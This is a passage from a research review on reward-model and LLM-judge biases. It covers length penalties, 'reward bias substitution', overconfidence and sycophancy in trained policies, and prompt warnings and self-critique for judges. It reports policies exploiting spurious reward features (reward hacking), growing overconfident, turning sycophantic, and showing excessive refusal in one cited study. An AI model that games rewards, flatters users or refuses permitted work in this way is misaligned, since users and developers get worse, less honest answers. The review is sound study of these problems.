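Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that any correction aimed at a single bias can strengthen another, which they call reward bias substitution. Spurious features tend to be correlated with one another and with quality, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from one may gain it from another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) described a similar problem in image classifiers, where suppressing one shortcut made the classifier rely more on others.

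### A length penalty and an overconfident model

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt (four in this case) and learns to make the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted a linear length penalty from each score:

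penalised reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

Training ran for 600 steps on general instructions, with four random seeds for each λ value (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12.

The researchers then tested the policies on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The model had to answer in its own words and state how likely its answer was to be right. They also checked general ability with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

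| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

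Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At λ = 8, every change except the one in MMLU is statistically significant, but the TriviaQA figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

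Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think it did so by discouraging hedging. Language models often qualify and elaborate more when they are unsure, so their uncertain answers are longer. Reward models also tend to prefer a confident tone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that biases towards length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist in five strong reward models. A hedged answer therefore loses points for its tone and, under the penalty, for its extra words.

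The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from the policy becoming less accurate and only 4 from it becoming more confident. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained policy's rewards depended more on confidence than before. They also did not measure how often the policy refused to answer. A refusal would count as a wrong answer, but they consider refusals an unlikely cause. MMLU is a limited check because the model answers with a single letter, so its answers cannot get shorter.

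### Why tests on fixed answers miss the problem

Benchmarks such as RewardBench score a reward model on a fixed set of answers. If a developer estimates a length correction on such a set and then checks it there, the length bias will seem to have disappeared, almost by construction. But training changes which answers the policy writes. With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training gives each answer a new probability:

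new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

An answer that the starting policy rarely wrote can become common if the reward model scores it highly. The benchmark may contain few answers like it, so the reward model can be wrong about them without losing much accuracy.

The formula also depends on the size of the scores, which most benchmarks don't measure. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks every pair as before, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling the KL penalty. Subtracting a length bonus usually changes the spread of the scores too, and that alone may change how the policy behaves.

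In DPO, length bias can be stronger on optimised answers than on test answers. Ryan Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward of a standard DPO policy correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the policy's own answers. When they added a length term to DPO, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on those answers in 11 of 12 settings.

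Scores on fixed answers still help predict how well an optimised policy will do. Xueru Wen and colleagues optimised policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy and used the other reward models to judge the results. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A developer choosing between two reward models should probably pick the more accurate one, though it won't necessarily produce the better policy.

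### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by its effect on the optimised policy. They compare the average true quality of the policy's answers with and without the correction, and check whether it has changed any spurious feature other than the one it targets.

| True quality of the policy's answers | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
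|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If a length correction makes answers better overall but also more flattering, a win rate will show only the improvement, so it is easy to miss that the correction strengthened another bias.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or length may have carried real information about quality, in which case any correction does harm. To tell the two apart, Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the correction at several fractions of its full strength and checking whether any of them beats no correction.

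Whether removing one bias strengthens another can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. A length correction based on human choices may affect sycophancy differently from one based on an LLM judge's choices, even if each removes the correlation with length in its own data.

Oddly, the classification counts any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even a decrease. If a length penalty made answers less flattering without changing their quality, the result would be classed as "neutral substitution", though most developers would be pleased with it.

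### Four policies with the same test scores

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

The proof uses a reward model like the one in the best-of-3 example, whose score is length plus confidence plus quality. Each feature follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. When a developer removes the length bonus, the optimised policy's average for any other feature changes by

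change = −(correlation with length) / β

The correlation here is between length and quality in the starting policy's answers. If longer answers are usually better, a policy no longer rewarded for length also loses some quality, and if they are usually worse, it gains some.

The researchers then consider four starting policies that differ only in these correlations. In the table, β is 1, and a correlation that can take any value between 0 and 0.5 is set to 0.1.

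| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and benchmark answers, so every benchmark score is the same. A developer could therefore publish a corrected reward model that improves one team's policy and damages another's.

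Confidence falls in the harmful substitution row, although the name implies that it should rise. Changing the correlation between length and confidence from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5, and the proof still works. A negative correlation is also more realistic if uncertain answers tend to be longer.

The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that the benchmark's answers don't come from the starting policy. It uses simple sums and bell curves to make the calculation easy, but the researchers also simulated a reward model with a squared length term and got the same range of outcomes. If the benchmark's answers do come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the result without training by weighting each answer by e^(score / β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

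The result shows that fixed-answer tests can fail, but not how often they do. An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* stated that the different outcomes "produce identical observables". The current abstract has "can produce", which is what the proof supports.

They also show that measuring the optimised policy is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in that policy's quality and features. Identifying the outcome this way also requires a measure of true quality, which developers lack for open-ended requests.

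### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, a post-hoc calibration by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the average score at each length. The second, by Fein and colleagues, averages the difference between the reward model's internal representations of long and short answers to the same prompt, and removes this "length direction" before the model computes its score. Several researchers, including Lamparth and Fein, worked on both this second method and the tests.

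A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one, with and without the corrections. On 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04.

But best-of-64 only compares answers to the same prompt, and the average strength of the correlation among those answers rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For example, a reward model might give answers to tutorial requests an average of 3 points at 800 tokens, and answers to simple factual questions an average of 1 point at 100 tokens, while length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Across all answers, the score rises by 2 points over 700 tokens. A calibration that removes this slope introduces a bias toward short answers within each prompt, lowering the score of a 900-token tutorial by 0.57 points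 relative to an equally good 700-token one.

The next table gives the correlation with length among answers to the same prompt. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the answers chosen with and without the correction, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
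|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the preference of all three Skywork models. It significantly lowered the win rate for two of the five reward models and raised it for two. Removing the length direction helped four models but also produced the largest loss, on the Allen model, which already slightly favoured short answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most accuracies changed by less than a point. The exceptions were the Allen model, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with calibration, and DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4% with the length direction removed.

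Most of these effects are small, and none has been shown to be substitution. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure the confidence or sycophancy of the chosen answers, so overcorrection could equally explain the losses. They also used the same calibration strength for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. The test shows that a correlation across all answers can be misleading. A developer could have detected this with a better test on fixed answers, by computing the correlation within each prompt, which requires no training.

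### Shorter answers and sycophancy

If agreeable answers are usually shorter than critical ones, a length penalty could also make a policy more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues checked whether agreeable answers are shorter, using existing data from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to posters whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that an LLM judge labelled as endorsing the poster were on average 125 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after allowing for differences between models and posts. This makes sense, since telling someone they behaved badly usually takes more explanation than agreeing with them.

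The link between reply length and sycophancy depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models had also given a separate verdict on whether the author was at fault. When they sided with the author in that verdict, their replies were only 15 characters shorter, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

Sycophancy did not clearly increase in the main experiment either. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without the penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that there was little room for an increase because the untrained model already switched 65% of the time, but a rate of 65% could still rise by 35 points.

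A length correction might even reduce sycophancy. Mohammad Beigi and colleagues found in 2026 that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for wordy answers also became more sycophantic, and that a policy trained to exploit a preference for sycophancy also became wordier. But sycophantic answers can be brief agreement or wordy flattery, so the effect of a length penalty probably depends on which the policy tends to write.

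### What published studies measure

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, including many of the methods for correcting finished scores or retraining reward models. None reports enough evidence to show that a mitigation succeeded by the review's definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests of calibration and the length direction. Another twelve report that the policy improved but don't track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen don't measure whether the policy improved. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers.

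This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the corrections failed. The gains Kim and colleagues report from counterfactual pairs, for instance, could reflect a policy that improved without side effects or one that improved but also became more overconfident.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then reporting changes in the answers' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They advise using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the proof shows that the outcome can depend on the starting policy. Developers should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, and any judge that measures quality should not share the reward's specification.

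These checks take more work than running a benchmark. But best-of-N requires no training and the confidence test needs only questions with known answers, so it would be reasonable to expect developers to run both.

### How much the experiment proves

The main weakness of the GRPO experiment is its strong length penalty. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, an 8-point lead means a 99.97% chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. With λ at 8, the penalty for 100 extra tokens cancels that lead.

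There was also little length bias to remove. Training without the penalty lengthened the average answer only from 192 to 204 tokens. A penalty of λ = 4 brought it back to 188, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. The harm became clear only at λ = 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. Defenders of single-bias corrections can fairly object that this experiment went well past correcting a bias. Lamparth and colleagues reply that four seeds are too few to detect a moderate effect at λ = 4, and the measures did move in the expected direction.

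A linear penalty is also the crudest available correction. Methods that train a reward model to ignore length while still rewarding content might do less damage. The proof gives no reason to skip testing them, but the experiment provides no evidence about how often they fail.

The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one training dataset. Yuchun Miao and colleagues provided some support from other models in 2025, when they used the same kind of penalty with PPO on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. They showed this through examples and did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy. Excessive refusal is a different fault from Llama's overconfidence, so developers may find it hard to predict which feature to watch.

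Other work on length penalties is more reassuring. In the write-up *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author describe training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with a length penalty. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning, and the models' written reasoning became more faithful in a test that slipped hints into MMLU questions. The penalty applied to reasoning on problems whose final answers are easy to check, and a policy has less to gain from sounding confident when its reward depends on being correct.

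The form of the penalty may matter too. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes GR³, which rescales rewards within each group of answers instead of subtracting a fixed amount for length. The method aims to make models concise without making them worse at solving problems. Even if it succeeds, the models could still become more confident or more sycophantic.

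In the best-of-3 example, removing the confidence bonus as well makes Z win, with a quality of 2.5. Correcting several biases together leaves a policy fewer features to exploit, but developers can only correct the biases they have thought of. Zifan Wang and colleagues audited the Skywork reward model used in the GRPO experiment. They tested 17 candidate features and found 10 that the model rewarded but a strong LLM judge disfavored. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words.

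## Does telling a judge about its bias change its verdicts?

Warning a judge about a bias can change many of its verdicts, but the effect depends on the bias. In a test of three recent models, warnings about invented citations raised accuracy by 12 to 24 percentage points, while warnings about length changed it by about one point in either direction. Judges did better when they reviewed their first verdict for length bias and then decided again. Strongly worded warnings lead some judges to declare ties between answers that differ in quality.

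### A long-standing request

In their 2023 prompt for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues asked the judge not to let length influence it, and Lukassen and colleagues used a prompt with the same instruction in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers either to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length or to cut every answer to a fixed length before judging.

Telling a judge to ignore length is different from telling it to penalise length. Asking for a penalty could worsen the bias of a judge that already marks long answers down. Cutting answers to a fixed length could remove the part the user needs, such as the end of a Git tutorial.

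A reward model that outputs only a score may not be able to follow an instruction such as "ignore length". Its training data usually contains no grading instructions, so it has never learned to treat them as rules for scoring.

Some newer reward models accept instructions. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines a scoring function S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle stated in ordinary language, Q is the user's prompt and X is the answer. The model should also follow principles it didn't see in training. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, which uses 487 samples to test whether reward models can assess an answer on one stated point, such as whether it contains repetition or irrelevant information. Such points are closer than a word count to what a length correction needs.

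### Bias that remains under instruction

Even a judge that can read an instruction may not follow it fully. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had two open models grade answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. The models also graded three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. The prompt told the models not to penalise any of these.

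Llama 3.3-70B still marked informal essays down by an average of 1.9 points out of ten, and Qwen 2.5-72B by 1.2. Essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.9 points, respectively. The penalties in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero. Only one of the twelve conditions in those subjects showed a statistically significant effect, and that could easily be chance.

Jadhav and colleagues correctly conclude that the instruction failed to prevent bias, but they didn't grade the same answers without it. Without the instruction, the penalties might have been twice as large. It is also harder to put an essay into slang without weakening its argument than to reword algebra such as "2x = 8", so some of the essays' lost marks may have been deserved.

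An older experiment suggests that judges also apply their own weights to the criteria in a prompt. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges rated answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and gave an overall verdict. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while the conciseness scores correlated only weakly. The criteria overlap, so the correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, but listing conciseness in the prompt didn't give it much weight.

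### Three judges and seven biases

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the same judges with and without a warning. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, using 500 items per bias.

The standard prompt asks for the correct answer and already tells the judge to be objective and avoid bias. The bias warning goes further by describing one particular bias. The length warning, for example, says that judges tend to favour longer answers, that a longer answer isn't necessarily more correct, and that only the final mathematical answer matters.

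The other main method is self-critique. The judge first gives a verdict under the standard prompt. It then reasons step by step about whether that verdict shows the named bias, and decides again using that analysis. This takes two extra model calls per comparison.

The length test pairs correct solutions to school mathematics problems with padded wrong ones. For the tests of citations, confident tone and formatting, Yin and colleagues had a language model add the feature being tested to wrong answers and make the correct ones plainer, more casual or less certain. In one example, the question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper that "documented" phones dying.

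Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent with the standard prompt, the warning and self-critique, in that order. For position bias, the cells instead give the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
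| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

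With the length warning, Claude got six more verdicts right out of 500, while gpt-oss got three fewer right and Gemma five fewer. Claude and gpt-oss had little room to improve. Gemma had more, since it chose the padded wrong answer in almost a quarter of cases, but the warning didn't help it. The formatting warning slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges.

In the table, warnings raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias and lowered it by at most two points in seven. The gains from warnings are less consistent than Yin and colleagues describe. Self-critique raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations.

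The researchers also tried an external critic, a separate model trained to detect biased verdicts, instead of the judge's own critique. It raised accuracy on length to 97.8% for Claude, 97.2% for gpt-oss and 89.4% for Gemma, beating self-critique for gpt-oss. But it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases on the three biases missing from its training data. It also made all three judges less consistent on position, even though it had been trained on that bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

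The confident-tone test may be too easy. In the paper's sample pair, the correct answer is supposed to be hedged but contains no hedging, and Claude scored 99% on the test without any help.

### A second look works better when it names length

Self-critique asks the judge to review its verdict and also tells it which bias to look for. To separate the two effects, Yin and colleagues gave Claude a general critique that asked only whether any systematic bias had influenced the verdict. Together with the warning, this means the length test covers all four combinations: a review, a named bias, both, or neither.

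| | Length bias not named | Length bias named |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Verdict, critique, second verdict | 94.8% | 98.6% |

Warning Claude about length bias or adding a general critique reduced its errors only slightly, but a critique that named length bias reduced them much more. Out of 500 verdicts, Claude made 30 errors with the standard prompt, 24 with the warning, 26 with the general critique and 7 with the critique that named length bias.

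Claude still reached 97.8% when the critique described all seven biases, including length, without saying which one applied. This is useful in practice because developers rarely know in advance which bias will affect a given comparison.

Naming the bias mattered less for most of the other biases. The general critique did slightly better than the specific one on position and positive tone, and Yin and colleagues conclude that it is nearly as effective overall. That doesn't hold for length, where the general critique achieved about a sixth of the specific one's gain. They ran this comparison only on Claude, and small differences mean little, since the same self-critique scores 91.8% on position in one table and 92.6% in another.

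A judge's tendency to defend its own verdict doesn't seem to be a serious problem for self-critique. Yin and colleagues tested this by telling Claude that the verdict under review came from a different model, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on any bias.

They suggest that a fixed warning isn't enough for biases such as length and formatting, which depend on the content of the answers. This seems plausible for mathematics. A warning that long solutions can be wrong doesn't show the judge where the mistake is in a particular solution, but a critique about length gives it a reason to recheck the longer one. With a general critique, the judge may find nothing suspicious. The accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't establish it.

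### Why the warning did better on citations

For invented citations, the order reversed, and the warning helped more than self-critique. With the standard prompt, Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-critique corrected 28. The warning also made three correct verdicts wrong, for a net gain of 59, while self-critique made none wrong.

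The difference comes from the critic's task, which is to decide whether the verdict shows bias. The prompt requires clear and specific evidence, and an answer of "no" in ambiguous cases. Claude often recognised that a citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias, because the judge might have chosen the answer for its relevance to the question.

In one example, the question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer says there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but adds "not totally sure though". The other answer says that Wakefield documented a link in 1998. Claude noted in its critique that the paper was fraudulent and that the journal had retracted it. But it judged the verdict for the second answer unbiased because that answer responded more directly to the question, so the wrong verdict did not change.

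The judge reads in the warning beforehand that references don't make a claim true and that an unsure answer may still be correct, so it only has to decide which answer is right, without considering motive. The correct answers in the test are casual or uncertain as well as uncited, so some of the warning's benefit may come from the advice about uncertainty. The Wakefield paper is a real publication, so this item tests deference to a bad source more than trust in an invented one.

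### A judge could pass by always choosing the shorter answer

In the length test, the padded answer is the wrong one, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% despite being badly biased. Likewise, a judge could get every citation item right by rejecting any answer that cites a source. The gains from warnings and self-critique could therefore come from fairer judgement or from a new bias in the opposite direction.

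Unlike Lukassen and colleagues, who padded correct answers, Yin and colleagues didn't add the features to the correct answers. It is therefore unknown whether self-critique would increase or reduce the penalty that judges from 2026 give to padded good answers.

The test is also a poor guide to how warnings affect close comparisons. A warning that changes almost no verdicts in mathematics, where the judge can find the error, might change many verdicts between two equally good blog posts. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their results apply to creative writing or open-ended dialogue.

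### Warnings, examples and reasoning models

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models trained to reason at length before answering are less biased as judges, and whether prompts could reduce their bias. It compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, with the ordinary models GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The tests added a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer, an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer, or an irrelevant sentence, or they changed the order of the answers. They did not cover length bias.

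Reasoning gave limited protection. On one set of preference pairs, the false majority claim lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%. In its written reasoning, the model typically began with an independent assessment, then changed the criteria until they fitted the majority view. The reasoning models were less affected on factual questions.

Wang and colleagues then tried three remedies on one preference dataset and one set of chemistry questions. The first was a warning that described all four biases. The second, a "self-reflection" prompt, was a single instruction to check one's reasoning for bias and adjust it. It named no bias and involved no second pass, so it is closer to a vague warning than to self-critique. The third was a set of five worked examples for each bias. The table gives the average accuracy of the five judges.

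| Test | Nothing added | Biasing claim added | With warning | With self-reflection | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority claim, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Expert endorsement, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert endorsement, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues report the gains relative to the second column, but the first column shows that removing bias can't explain all of them. On preference pairs, the expert's endorsement lowered the judges' accuracy by only 1 point, yet the examples raised it by 14. The endorsement always supported a wrong answer, both in the test and in the example printed in the paper. The judges may have learned to reject whatever the expert recommends, which would be overcorrection.

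The last row is easier to interpret. The endorsement lowered accuracy in chemistry by 16 points, and the warning recovered 14 of them. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that warnings work well against appeals to authority. Warnings did little to reduce bias from the order of the answers, changing average accuracy by no more than 2 points.

The paper also claims that self-reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models. Averaged by model type, its figures show a gain of 12 points for reasoning models and 8 for ordinary ones in the first row, but almost identical gains in the other three rows. Results for single models are too noisy to confirm the claim or rule it out. For example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the chemistry questions with nothing added ranged from 76% to 95% across the paper's four experiments.

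The DeepSeek models tended to favour the answer shown last. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 was 60% accurate when the correct answer came first and 85% when it came second. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned from examples in which reasoning leads up to a final answer, and so treated the first answer as a draft of the second. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The preference for the second answer grew stronger, although the phrase contains no information about either one.

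A judge's tendency to give weight to reflective wording is called superficial reflection bias. DeepSeek-V3 showed it too, so it isn't confined to models trained specifically to reason, and similar training data may be the cause. The bias may also weaken self-critique, because a judge could be swayed by the reflective wording in its own critique even when the critique is poor.

### When a warning turns real differences into ties

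A judge that is allowed to declare ties can respond to a warning about its bias by declaring one. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this with citations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash as the main judges.

The first test used pairs of answers with the same content, but one answer in each pair also displayed source titles and citation markers. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 86% of the time, Claude 51% and DeepSeek 47%. When given a strict instruction to ignore citations, the judges called all of these pairs ties, which is the right result for equivalent answers.

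These preferences seem to conflict with Lukassen and colleagues' finding that recent judges tend to mark answers down for invented references. But the citations here repeat genuine evidence already in the answer, so judges had less reason to distrust them.

Zhao and colleagues then built two sets of 100 pairs in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion but the uncited one is better. In the near-equal set, the uncited answer is only slightly more specific. Two human annotators mostly chose a tie, and both preferred the uncited answer in just one pair. In the clear-gap set, the cited answer leaves out a necessary piece of support. For example, one question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both answers say Coahuila, in Mexico. The uncited answer gives evidence about a group called the Mascogos and explains their connection to the Black Seminoles, which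 the cited answer leaves out. Both annotators preferred the uncited answer in 91 of the clear-gap pairs.

Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the weaker, cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons between answers of nearly equal quality, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The mildest warning reduced all three rates to zero. When one answer was clearly better, the unwarned judges chose it at least 99.5% of the time, so a warning could hardly improve their verdicts but could make them worse.

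The next table shows errors per 200 comparisons, 100 from each set. An error means that the cited answer won a near-equal pair, or that the judge failed to choose the better answer in a clear-gap pair.

| Instruction to the judge | Claude: cited answer wins a near-equal pair | Claude: clear gap missed | Claude: total | GPT-5.5: total | DeepSeek: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50.5 | 25 |
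| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 17.5 |
| Judge correctness first, with completeness of support as a tiebreaker | 0 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 1 | 21 |
| Declare a tie if the final answers match | 0 | 89 | 89 | 98 | 85 |

The mildest warning gives the fewest errors for all three judges. Stronger wording can't reduce the wins for cited answers any further, so it only adds ties. When a judge misses a difference in quality, it nearly always declares a tie rather than choosing the weaker answer.

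The last row is unsurprising, because its instruction tells the judge to disregard missing support, and Zhao and colleagues include it only as an extreme case. The row above it is more worrying, because Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of the clear-gap comparisons even though that prompt explicitly allows the judge to prefer an answer with more complete support. If a tie counts as half a win, a system that gave the better answer every time would score 100% from Claude with no warning and only about 86% under this instruction.

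The best choice also depends on how many comparisons are close. Without a warning, DeepSeek makes many errors when two answers are nearly equal in quality and almost none when the gap is clear. If nine pairs in ten had a clear gap, it would make 5.8 errors per 200 comparisons without a warning and 6.3 with the mildest warning. The warning would help a developer comparing two similar versions of one model, but a developer comparing a weak system with a strong one might be better off without it.

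Ties are less of a danger when one answer is plainly wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time in such cases. However, their detailed figures for these cases come from a procedure that removes the citations before judging, not from the strictest instructions.

How much a given warning reduces accuracy depends on the task as well as the judge. In a smaller test with 50 pairs of financial calculations, the weaker answer skipped a step in the arithmetic. Under the correctness-first instruction, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time, compared with 71.5% on the earlier pairs, while DeepSeek fell from 79% to 46%. A prompt tested on one judge and one kind of question may therefore have quite different effects with another judge or kind of question.

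Two of the stronger instructions in these citation experiments also tell the judge to disregard length and polish, so developers who warn judges about length in similar terms risk the same loss. A warning about padding may also be unnecessary. When Zhao and colleagues added empty text to an answer without any citations, the three judges preferred the unpadded original in 92% to almost 100% of comparisons, with no warning.

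## Should a judge reason about its bias or be kept from what triggers it?

Reasoning helps most when the judge can check which answer is right, while hiding the biasing feature helps most when someone can delete it without changing the content. Open-ended questions often have no right answer to check, and nobody can remove an answer's length without changing the answer, so neither approach suits length bias well there. Developers therefore have to use partial substitutes for hiding length, or combine the two approaches.

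### The two positions

People who favour reasoning want the judge to see all the evidence and weigh it. A judge that reads the answers can tell the useful length of the Git tutorial from the padding in a long answer about 91, which a rule about word counts can't do.

Withholding material can also make a judge miss flaws. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its sources didn't include this information. A judge given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the sources, it pointed out that one of them listed a price range per square foot.

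The other position is insulation, or keeping the biasing feature away from the judge. Its supporters argue that knowing about a bias doesn't reveal how large it is in a given case. Suppose a judge favours the longer of two answers 70 to 30 and knows that it tends to favour length. It should keep its verdict if length added 5 of those 70 points, but reverse it if length added 25. To tell which, the judge would need to know what it would have decided had the answers been equally long.

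People who know a fact are bad at estimating what they would have thought without it, even when researchers tell them to correct for knowing it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias that shows this effect.

For many inputs, both positions lead to the same choice about what to show the judge. For example, a judge checking facts should see the sources but doesn't need to see which company's model wrote the answer. The positions differ on features such as length and formatting, which sometimes mislead the judge but can also help it assess an answer.

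### A second model that reasons about the verdict

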